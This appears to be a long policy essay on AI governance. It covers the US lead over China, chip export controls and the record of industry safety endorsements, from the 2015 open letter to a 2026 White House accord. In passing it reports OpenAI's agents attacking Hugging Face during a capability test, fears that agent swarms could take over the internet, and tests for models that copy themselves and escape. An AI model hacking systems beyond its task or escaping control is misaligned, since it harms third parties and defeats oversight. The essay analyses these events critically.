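Estimates of the American lead vary with what people measure. Amodei put the lead in models at 6 to 12 months at times. The gap in hardware looks far bigger. Huawei is China's leading AI chip designer, and The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China* reports an analysis, cited by Anthropic, that puts the total computing capacity of Huawei's chips at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese companies still stay close to the frontier, which Anthropic attributes partly to smuggled chips and rented American computing power in foreign data centres. If Anthropic is right, the Huawei figures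 understate the computing power Chinese companies can use.

Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In a policy paper, Anthropic argues that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. Anthropic would gain commercially from controls that weaken its Chinese competitors, so its evidence needs independent checking, but the argument about chips doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives.

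Export controls could give American companies more time to slow down. Suppose they are nine months ahead, then slow to half speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The Chinese companies catch up after 18 months. In that time the American companies have made nine months' less progress than they would have at full speed, so they have used their whole lead to gain nine months for safety work. If export controls kept Chinese companies at three-quarters of full speed, catching up would take 36 months and the gain would be 18 months, which is within the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants.

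Chinese progress may also depend on American progress. Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American models would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. The American lead would then shrink more slowly than the first calculation suggests, at least until Chinese companies could advance on their own. On the other hand, a slowdown would give China more time to build chips, and the US government has allowed some chip sales that weaken its export controls.

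Any part of the American lead used to slow down now would also be unavailable later. Amodei suggested that widening the lead over three to five years could give both countries more room to negotiate limits later. But he feared that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right about the danger, most of that extra room would come too late. Slowing down in the meantime would shrink the lead he hopes to widen, unless controls slow Chinese companies more than pacing slows American ones.

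Lifland, who favours an early pause, thinks the American lead over China is far too short for the slowdown he wants. He would resume research only if talks with China failed and Beijing seemed determined to race. Even then, he would have American companies go as slowly as they could without losing, while trying to slow China down. His plan answers the objection that a pause would have to continue regardless of what China does. But it also requires Washington to judge when talks have failed, and some of the lead would be gone by then.

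### Chinese reactions

Chinese state media saw the September proposal as an attempt to hold China back. *China Daily*, an English-language state newspaper, wrote that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The newspaper also compared the plan to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The *Global Times*, a tabloid owned by the Communist Party, accused Amodei of trying to preserve American dominance and "exclude China from the global AI governance system".

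Alberto's newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, which quotes the *Global Times*, also attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping. That claim needs an official source before anyone relies on it. *The Black Box Problem* (2026), from the investment newsletter Fat Tail Daily, reports a Chinese response that called the warnings "fearmongering" and "malicious competition", but does not name the speaker. These comments show how Chinese state media received the proposal, but they are weak evidence of what Beijing would accept in private. The two governments agreed to open a dialogue on AI later that month.

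Amodei's third step was coordination with authoritarian governments, so the newspapers exaggerated in saying that he excluded China. Their complaint about the terms has more substance, because he wants China to accept limits eventually but also wants to deny it the chips it would need to catch up before then.

In the two-company example, both sides get a payoff of 4 if they slow down together. A country that expected to stay permanently in second place might value that outcome at only 1. If it valued racing together at 2, it would prefer to race, and better inspection wouldn't change its mind. Export controls could therefore make it safer for American companies to slow down alone while making China less willing to slow down with them. Supporters of controls answer that a larger lead would give Washington more leverage, which is plausible if Washington is prepared to relax some controls in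 exchange for Chinese limits.

The early nuclear age gives little reason to expect that being far behind will make a rival accept limits. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed to give them up once a system of international control was working. The Soviet Union refused and built its own bombs. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when their arsenals were roughly equal. This is only one case, so it can't settle what China would do about AI.

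Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements, which avoid some of this difficulty. For example, a ban on AI assistance with biological weapons would leave neither country further behind in the race. It would also serve China's interests as much as America's, since a pandemic would reach both.

His more ambitious idea is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement that both countries would accept. Checking compliance would require inspectors to see how companies in both countries use models for research. Anthropic kept the design of its models off limits even to METR, an evaluator it had chosen. It would have much more reason to worry about Chinese inspectors, and Chinese companies would have the same worry about American inspectors.

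## Earlier endorsements, 2015 to early 2026, and what followed them

Musk and Hassabis signed their first joint appeal for safer AI in January 2015, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Altman's record is almost as long. Enough time has passed since these older cases to check what the endorsers did next and whether a law followed. It is harder to tell what would have happened without the endorsements, because governments had often already begun to act.

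### Research money and shared principles

The 2015 appeal was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. It called for more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and it didn't require signatories to stop doing anything. Musk signed it and within days gave the institute $10 million. That summer the institute awarded about $7 million, some of it from another donor, to 37 research teams. Very few people were paying for such research at the time, so most of those projects probably wouldn't have gone ahead without him. In December he, Altman and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit that would build AI for everyone's benefit.

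Two years later the institute published 23 principles drawn up at a conference at Asilomar, in California. Musk and Hassabis also signed them. According to one principle, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Another calls for strict control of AI systems that improve themselves recursively, which is close to what Amodei wanted from Congress in 2026. Neither principle had any means of enforcement. California's legislature passed a nonbinding resolution in support of the principles in 2018, but it's hard to find anything a company did differently because of it.

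### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked for much more. It called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If they couldn't arrange it quickly, governments were to impose it. The labs would use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense in 2023.

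The institute based part of its case on OpenAI's statement that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increased computing power. "We agree. That point is now," the institute wrote in the letter. Altman didn't sign. He told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April that the letter lacked technical nuance about where to pause, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. If so, OpenAI may have come fairly close to doing what the letter asked, for its own reasons and without endorsing it.

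Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, including Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, the chief executive of Stability AI. The institute's website now shows 31,810 signatures. Most of the people who could have carried out the pause did not sign, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Stability AI was best known for generating images, and its language models were far weaker than GPT-4, so the pause would not have affected Mostaque's company. Most of the other signatories weren't training systems that the pause would have covered either.

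Musk was an exception, because he was starting an AI company. eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* reports a Nevada filing that dates the company's founding to 9 March, 13 days before the date on the letter. When xAI launched in July, Fortune (2023) repeated an account that he had bought thousands of Nvidia processors for the project by April. Fortune also reported that Reid Hoffman, who had co-founded a rival AI company, said he looked "a little bit askance" at anyone who called for a pause while speeding up their own work.

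Musk did not technically break the letter's terms, as *Grok This*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, points out. xAI released its first model, Grok, seven months after the letter, once its six-month period had ended, and didn't claim that Grok was more powerful than GPT-4. But this shows how little he could have lost by following the letter. A ceiling at the level of GPT-4 would have kept OpenAI from advancing while a newcomer caught up, as in the invented example of a leader and a follower.

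"I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause," Musk told a conference in France in June 2023, adding that he had wanted to state his view for the record (Fortune, 2023). When a lawyer asked him about the letter years later, during his court case against OpenAI, he called it "just an open, non-binding letter", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. According to the same source, he signed before he incorporated xAI, but the Nevada filing shows he incorporated the company first.

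### Why people signed it

Musk's attitude was common. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 of the people who replied. Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not share the fears of an apocalypse expressed in the letter.

Some signatories hardly agreed with the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and an anonymous signatory hadn't read all of it. They signed because they expected the letter to get attention from developers, regulators and the public. Vardi valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market.

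Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, had a more practical reason. He thought the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious". An executive who wanted to delay a model could point to the letter when investors complained. Reiner believed that companies had slowed down somewhat as a result, though he admitted that nobody could know. An endorsement could plausibly work this way even when everyone ignores its main demand. However, no frontier company is known to have cited the letter as its reason for a delay.

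This was a student paper without peer review, about three-quarters of the people contacted never replied, and the interviewees approved how the paper represented them. Even so, a small sample is enough to show that a count of signatures can't measure support for a letter's main proposal, because a respected computer scientist could sign the letter while rejecting most of it. Many signatories of the pause letter were endorsing its general direction, not necessarily the pause itself.

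No pause followed. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom" and that he had never expected the letter to stop them. He and the signatories had wanted to start a discussion, and politicians joined one within weeks. But when the letter appeared, ChatGPT had been out for four months and was already one of the fastest-growing consumer products ever, and the European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021. The letter therefore probably did not put AI on politicians' agenda, though it may have made it respectable for them to discuss extreme risks.

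### Altman asks the Senate for licences

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and the AI critic Gary Marcus (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Altman wanted a new government agency to license the most capable AI systems and revoke licences when necessary. The agency would set safety standards, and a model would have to pass specific tests before release, such as one for whether it could copy itself and escape into the outside world. He also wanted Congress to require audits by independent experts.

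Altman's main reservation was that the rules should apply only above some threshold of capability, leaving small companies and open-source projects alone. Critics saw this as a way to protect OpenAI's lead. The threshold also fit OpenAI's own products more closely than anyone else's, so he was asking for rules that would have applied to his company first.

Senators from both parties supported a federal agency, including Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and Republican Lindsey Graham, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Montgomery preferred to regulate particular uses of AI. Fortune (2023) reported the same day that there was "no immediate sign" that Congress would write sweeping rules, and Congress never did. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that included licences, but Congress did not pass it. President Biden's executive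 order that October was more modest. It required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Altman's proposal depended on Congress except for independent audits, which OpenAI could have commissioned without a law. The company let some outsiders test GPT-4 before release, but it did not promise evaluators "employee-like access" until September 2026, more than three years after Altman told the Senate that audits should be compulsory.

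### OpenAI in Brussels

While Altman was touring world capitals in favour of regulation, Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, revealed OpenAI's correspondence with European officials about the AI Act, obtained through freedom of information requests.

The Act sorts AI systems by risk, and high-risk systems must meet strict requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight. OpenAI argued in a September 2022 paper that "GPT-3 is not a high-risk system" by itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. Under that approach, most of the burden would fall on, for example, a company that used GPT-3 to screen job applicants, rather than on OpenAI. Google and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, made much the same argument.

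OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have counted a system as high risk if it produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. It thought labelling would be enough. The company wanted exceptions for minor uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a teacher to check, and permission to update a system for safety reasons without waiting for a new assessment.

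The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and did not treat general-purpose systems as high risk by default. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, complained that OpenAI boasted to politicians about its safety measures but refused when someone proposed making them the legal minimum.

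The charge of hypocrisy is fair but needs qualification. OpenAI wrote its paper eight months before Altman's testimony and before it released ChatGPT, so he may have changed his mind. The two positions can also be consistent, since someone could want licences for systems much more powerful than GPT-3 and light rules for GPT-3 itself. OpenAI told Perrigo that officials had asked for its comments, and that it later supported a separate category for powerful "foundation models". Still, Altman's conduct supports the charge. In May 2023, the month of his testimony, he said OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, though he soon withdrew the remark.

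It's also uncertain how much difference OpenAI made, because larger companies were lobbying for the same result and some of its requests had good arguments behind them. OpenAI avoided the high-risk label, but the law that the EU adopted in 2024 still requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents.

### One sentence about extinction

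Two weeks after the Senate hearing, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. It ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. No signatory attached a reservation or needed to, because the statement proposed no measure. On the four-part scale of what a leader can do by speaking up, signing it only affirmed a risk.

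Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, accuses Altman of going on to build "the exact systems those statements warned about at competitive speed". Altman did, as did Amodei and Hassabis, but they broke no promise, since the statement didn't ask anyone to stop. A fairer question is what people who believed the statement should have done. OpenAI gave one answer five weeks later, in July, when it announced a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

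This promise was much better than most because it included a number and would be expensive to keep. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had been struggling for computing power. *Fortune* then reported, citing unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20%. Outsiders could not have checked this while the team existed because OpenAI never published how it divided its computing power.

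Britain's government held an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging that AI could do catastrophic harm. The extinction statement may have influenced the declaration's wording. But the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street six days before the statement came out, so any influence they had on him may well have been mostly private.

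### The White House commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who reported flaws, help people recognise AI-generated content, publish reports on what their models could do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. They said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

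The most important qualification was that the July version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than the best already available, which exempted everything the companies were selling at the time. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. Without this change, a company that never reached the frontier could have signed without the commitments ever applying to its models.

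*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses how well the 16 companies had kept their commitments by the end of 2024. It breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. Two researchers independently answered each question for each company from its public documents, and the whole team settled disagreements.

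OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each got 67%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53%, but scores differed widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Help people recognise AI content | 92% | Companies with no audio or image models passed automatically |
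| Publish reports on models | 64% | Every company described what its model could do |
| Study risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Share information about risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government |
| Test for dangerous abilities | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
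| Work on society's greatest problems | 35% | No company met the part about helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Half the companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | Most companies published nothing that counted |

The last row has two figures because the paper gives Palantir 0% for protecting weights in one place and 100% in another.

### What the scores can and can't establish

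A company earned a point only if its public documents showed that it had kept that part of its promise, so it could score zero for work it had done but not disclosed. This matters most for security, where a company has good reason not to publish details, though Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company documented each security measure. A score can also overstate what a company has done. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

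The automatic passes also distort the ranking. A company that made only text models automatically received four of the 30 points, as many as Apple earned in total.

The two researchers agreed on 75.6% of their first answers, which the paper calls substantial, but two people answering yes-or-no questions at random would agree about half the time. The wording of the commitments caused much of the disagreement, because it is hard to decide whether a company has taken steps to "advance privacy" when nobody has said what would count.

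The scores don't show whether the commitments changed anything. The companies all reported their models' capabilities, but they would have done that anyway to attract customers. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with about 45% for the eight that signed next. The paper suggests that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which seems likely, since those companies helped to negotiate them. To measure the effect, someone would have had to record what each company was doing before July 2023.

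Some changes look real. Only two companies shared safety information with the government, and both had signed formal agreements letting a new federal institute test their models. The commitments had promised this kind of sharing, which would have been difficult without a government partner. The commitments also gave the Biden administration a starting point for its executive order. They technically remained in place after Trump revoked the order, which suggests that few people gave them much weight.

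Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify exactly what a company must do and what evidence would prove it has done so, and that each company report publicly after six months on what it has changed. The 2026 pledges on embedded evaluators were more precise than earlier commitments, because most people know roughly what an employee can see.

### The first California bill

Voluntary promises were easy to support because nobody could enforce them. In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have written some of the same ideas into law. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations in training. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters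 such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued them.

OpenAI opposed the bill, and Google and Meta also objected to it. In an August letter, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government. This was consistent with Altman's testimony, in which he had asked for a federal agency. But no federal law was close to passing, so in practice OpenAI was choosing to have no binding rules rather than accept state ones.

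Musk posted that the decision was "a tough call" but that California should "probably" pass the bill. This endorsement was more significant than his signature on the pause letter because xAI was then building one of the world's largest computing clusters, and the bill would soon have covered its models. The bill would also have covered OpenAI, which he was suing.

In July Anthropic said it would support the bill only with amendments. It wanted the state to punish companies mainly for actual disasters, rather than for failing to follow prescribed precautions, and it didn't want a new state agency for frontier models. Wiener accepted many of these changes. In August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was "not certain of this", and he stopped short of asking Newsom to sign it.

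So Anthropic's reservations had more effect than its endorsement. The company used the prospect of its support to get a narrower bill, then gave support so hesitant that the governor could easily ignore it. Supporters of the original bill were annoyed, with some reason. But Amodei has consistently argued that rigid early rules would target the wrong things, and the amended bill had a better chance of becoming law.

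More than 100 current and former employees of frontier companies asked Newsom to sign, some against their employers' position. He vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether people would use them for anything risky, and so might miss a smaller, more dangerous model. OpenAI's argument for leaving regulation to the federal government doesn't seem to have persuaded him, since he wrote that California might well need to act alone if Congress didn't. But the combined opposition of the technology industry and several prominent Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, made a veto much easier.

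### The second California bill

Newsom asked a group of experts to propose something better. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener built a second bill, SB 53, around these ideas.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent disasters | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
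| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Did not endorse |
| Anthropic | Hesitant support after amendments | Endorsed |
| Result | Vetoed on 29 September 2024 | Signed on 29 September 2025 |

On 8 September 2025, Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to endorse California's SB 53. It would have preferred a federal law but wrote that powerful AI would be developed whether or not Washington had agreed on one. The legislature passed the bill five days later. In August, OpenAI had asked Governor Newsom to treat companies as complying with the state's rules if they already met federal or European ones, and it welcomed the law only after he signed it.

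Anthropic's endorsement probably helped, since Newsom could point to a leading AI company that wanted the law, but it's unlikely to have been decisive. The bill followed the recommendations of the governor's own experts, omitted most of what companies had attacked in SB 1047, and was nearly through the legislature when Anthropic endorsed it.

The law also required few changes from Anthropic, which already published a safety framework and test results. Anthropic presented this as an advantage, because rivals would have to meet the same standard and none of them could quietly drop it. That is a sensible reason to support a law, and it differs from the bootlegger's reason, since all the large developers could comply easily. But because compliance was easy, Anthropic's support for SB 53 doesn't show whether it would support a law that hurt its business.

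### Altman returns to the Senate

On 8 May 2025, almost two years after he had asked for licences, Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, strongly opposed regulating AI. When Cruz asked about requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful AI, Altman said it would be "disastrous" for American leadership. He wanted light federal rules that wouldn't slow companies down, and thought industry should work out its own standards first. He said it would be very difficult to comply with 50 different sets of state rules.

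A licence is a form of government approval, so this was a reversal. Altman could justify it by what he had learned since 2023, as Chinese companies were much closer to the frontier by 2025 and he had watched Europe struggle to apply its complicated law. But the reversal also closely tracked a change in politics. In 2023 senators were mostly worried about repeating their failure to regulate social media. By the time he testified in 2025, they wanted to beat China, and the new president had just revoked Biden's order.

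OpenAI's lobbying had already changed. In 2024 it told California to leave regulation to the federal government. In March 2025 it proposed to the White House that companies which cooperated voluntarily with the federal government should be exempt from state AI laws. Now its chief executive was telling the federal government not to require approval. None of these positions is unreasonable by itself, but together they meant that OpenAI opposed every demanding rule that had a chance of applying. By September 2026 OpenAI was again asking for mandatory national rules.

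That August, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in pledges to support candidates who opposed strict AI laws. He gave his own money, not the company's, but his donation shows that a chief executive's testimony is only one of the ways a company's people try to influence policy.

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Amodei had fought the ban, but the vote is weak evidence of his influence. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also objected, and senators have far more reason to listen to their own governors than to the head of an AI company.

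In the summer of 2025, the European Union published a code of practice that companies could sign to show how they would comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing was voluntary, but Meta still had to comply with the Act by some other route.

### A ban that no frontier company's head signed

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and strong public support for building it. The statement drew more conventional celebrities than the earlier letters. Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon signed it, as did the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The institute now lists 134,015 signatures, over four times as many as the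 pause letter.

Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Musk and Zuckerberg did not sign the new statement, though three of them had called AI an extinction risk in 2023 and it seemed to follow from that earlier warning. All of their companies were trying to build something like the technology it would have banned, and Meta had recently named its AI division after that technology. Declining to endorse a proposal that would have stopped their main project was at least honest, and it makes the 2026 agreement easier to understand, since pacing let them continue that work.

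The Sanders-Casar bill of September 2026 would turn a similar demand into law. The attack on Hugging Face happened between the statement and the bill, so the statement may have partly inspired the bill but had less influence on its timing.

### How Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Anthropic had made the most demanding promise of any frontier company. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed it to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place first. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies including OpenAI, Google and xAI promised to publish similar frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks within the limits they had set.

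The policy did change what Anthropic did. In May 2025 the company applied stricter security and stronger protections against misuse to Claude Opus 4. It took these expensive measures because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. But Anthropic writes its own policy, so it can also make the rules easier to meet. In the same month, it narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered some sophisticated insiders.

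In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause. It would now consider delaying development if it believed that it had a significant lead and that the risk of catastrophe was serious, but would not promise to stop while competitors were level or ahead.

Anthropic gave several reasons. If a careful developer stopped while careless ones continued, it argued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It had hoped its thresholds would create agreement about when models became dangerous, but testing methods had left many results ambiguous. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and had not written the rules Anthropic expected to follow its example. One company probably could not achieve some of the security measures in its plan alone, especially those against the most capable states.

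These are serious arguments, and the first is the prisoner's dilemma. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. Its pledge was valuable because it didn't depend on what they did, and the company withdrew it when models were getting close to the abilities it was written for. The pledge had failed to bind the company. Critics said so loudly, and Anthropic evidently judged that it could bear the embarrassment.

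Within a year of dropping the promise, Anthropic paused some training and postponed its next pretraining run. It had done neither while the promise was in force, so the promise was a poor predictor of when Anthropic would stop. Anthropic's decision in February that it couldn't promise to stop alone also helps explain the September essay, in which it asked everyone to slow down together.

### Which endorsements led to action

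| Case | What it required of the endorser | What followed | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 research letter | Nothing, but Musk gave money | Grants for safety research | Probably not |
| Pause letter | Little, for most who signed | No pause | Politicians were already turning to AI |
| Altman's call for licences | Nothing until Congress acted | No licensing law | Does not apply |
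| Extinction statement | Nothing | An international summit | Probably |
| White House commitments | Eight loosely worded duties | Uneven compliance | Much of it |
| Anthropic's letters on SB 1047 | Accepting an amended bill | A narrower bill, then a veto | The veto, probably; the amendments, less likely |
| Anthropic on SB 53 | Mostly what it did already | A law | Probably |

Endorsers usually followed through when they could act alone, without giving up too much, and others could check whether they had. Musk's donation is the simplest example, and Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4 are the most impressive. OpenAI could fulfill its 20% compute pledge alone, and perhaps without giving up too much, but outsiders couldn't check whether it did. When acting on an endorsement depended on rivals or Congress, the endorser could wait indefinitely without breaking a promise.

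There is no clear case before 2026 of a frontier company firmly supporting a bill that was close to passing and would have forced it to do something expensive. Musk's support for SB 1047 comes nearest, but he qualified it with "probably". Companies asked for strong rules when such rules were far off, as Altman did in 2023, and supported mild ones when they were about to pass, as Anthropic did in 2025. This could be selfishness, or it could be because the bills lawmakers can pass are usually mild. We can't tell which from the record, because no strict bill reached the point where a company's firm support might have saved it. SB 1047 was the best opportunity for such support, and only Anthropic was in a position to give it.

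Company influence is easier to find in the details of legislation than in whether it passed. Wiener rewrote SB 1047 after Anthropic's first letter, and European lawmakers dropped wording that OpenAI had opposed. Both companies wanted lawmakers to require less. That is easier to achieve than persuading them to require more, because a legislator who removes a clause loses one opponent and seldom needs new votes.

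By these standards, Altman's September 2026 pledge on evaluators was more likely from the start to produce results than his agreement to pace frontier development. That agreement depended on competitors, as did the pause letter he had refused to sign.

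## How governments responded to the September 2026 endorsements

President Trump rejected the case for slowing down. By 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. That month he also called the idea that AI could take over the world a "hoax", and he spoke by phone with Jensen Huang while Huang was on stage. But on 29 September he signed an agreement on AI safety with Amodei, Musk and four other technology leaders.

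Several things could explain why he changed his mind. The most obvious is the leaders' endorsement of pacing, but OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face in July, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. The government had also begun working with AI companies before the essay. On 7 August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) described a new and largely confidential process that could influence how companies develop advanced AI.

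### How to tell whether words changed policy

California's governor signed two laws on outside checks on AI, SB 813 and AB 1405, before Amodei published his essay, so the essay can't have caused them. Earlier endorsements may have helped, since companies had publicly supported such checks for years. Altman, for example, asked the Senate for compulsory audits in 2023.

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera calls this kind of evidence a hoop test. A claim that fails the test is rejected, but passing it proves little. Any government action after 12 September passes, including actions the government would have taken anyway.

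Shared wording can be stronger evidence if it is unusual. People in AI safety have talked about independent evaluators for years, so the drafters of an official document could have picked up that phrase from many places. "Employee-like access" is much more distinctive. If it appeared in a bill a month after the essay, that would be close to what Van Evera calls a smoking gun, evidence that is hard to explain unless the claim is true.

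Officials can also say what influenced them, though they have reasons not to be fully candid. A president who wants credit for an agreement is unlikely to say that he got the idea from a chief executive he dislikes, while the chief executive is tempted to claim too much influence. The most useful statements are therefore those that reduce the credit the speaker can claim.

The last check is to look for other possible causes and consider what would probably have happened without the endorsements. Researchers who study lobbying also compare the outcome with what each side asked for, a method Andreas Dür called preference attainment in 2008. It shows who got what they wanted, but they may have got it by luck rather than through lobbying.

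### What the six companies promised

The one-page agreement is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* lists the signatories as Trump, Amodei, Musk, Huang, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Neither Altman nor Hassabis signed personally. Altman was giving a keynote at an OpenAI event that day, and Hassabis runs a part of Google, whose chief executive signed.

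Each company promised four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking into systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether the controls work;
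- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Their only statement about legislation was that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The promise about hacking is the most specific of these. Companies must ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Unlike the promise to monitor capabilities, this one isn't limited to training and deployment, so it would cover a capability test like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The word "unintended" presumably allows authorised security testing.

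Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally binding. It carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, according to The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is also no common auditor or agreed testing method. Each company can choose who inspects it and how.

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, describes that freedom as a strength because it avoids government licensing. It also suggests that the Accord has more force than it seems to, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act on broken promises. The FTC might be able to act against a company that hired no auditor, but it would be much harder to act against one that hired a lenient auditor, because nobody has defined what makes a control "robust". Trump named the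 Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC, as the agencies that would deal with AI misuse.

Several people attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The missing signatures from Microsoft and Amazon are the most noticeable because both companies joined the White House commitments of 2023. It isn't clear whether they declined or weren't asked. A rule that only frontier companies should sign would explain some of the missing signatures, but not why Nvidia signed.

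### The Accord beside Amodei's three steps

| Amodei's September plan | Closest promise in the Accord | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators with ongoing, employee-like access | An independent external auditor or evaluator | A place inside the company, a level of access, a right to publish |
| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Regular meetings on standards and best practices | Any limit on pace |
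| Coordination with authoritarian governments | Nothing | The whole step |

In November Amodei wrote that the Accord "advocated similar steps" to the embedded evaluators Anthropic had promised. The comparison is generous, because a company could keep its promise under the Accord by inviting an auditor in for two weeks a year. The auditor also has to find out only whether the company's controls operate as intended, and could truthfully report that a weak monitoring system was working exactly as designed.

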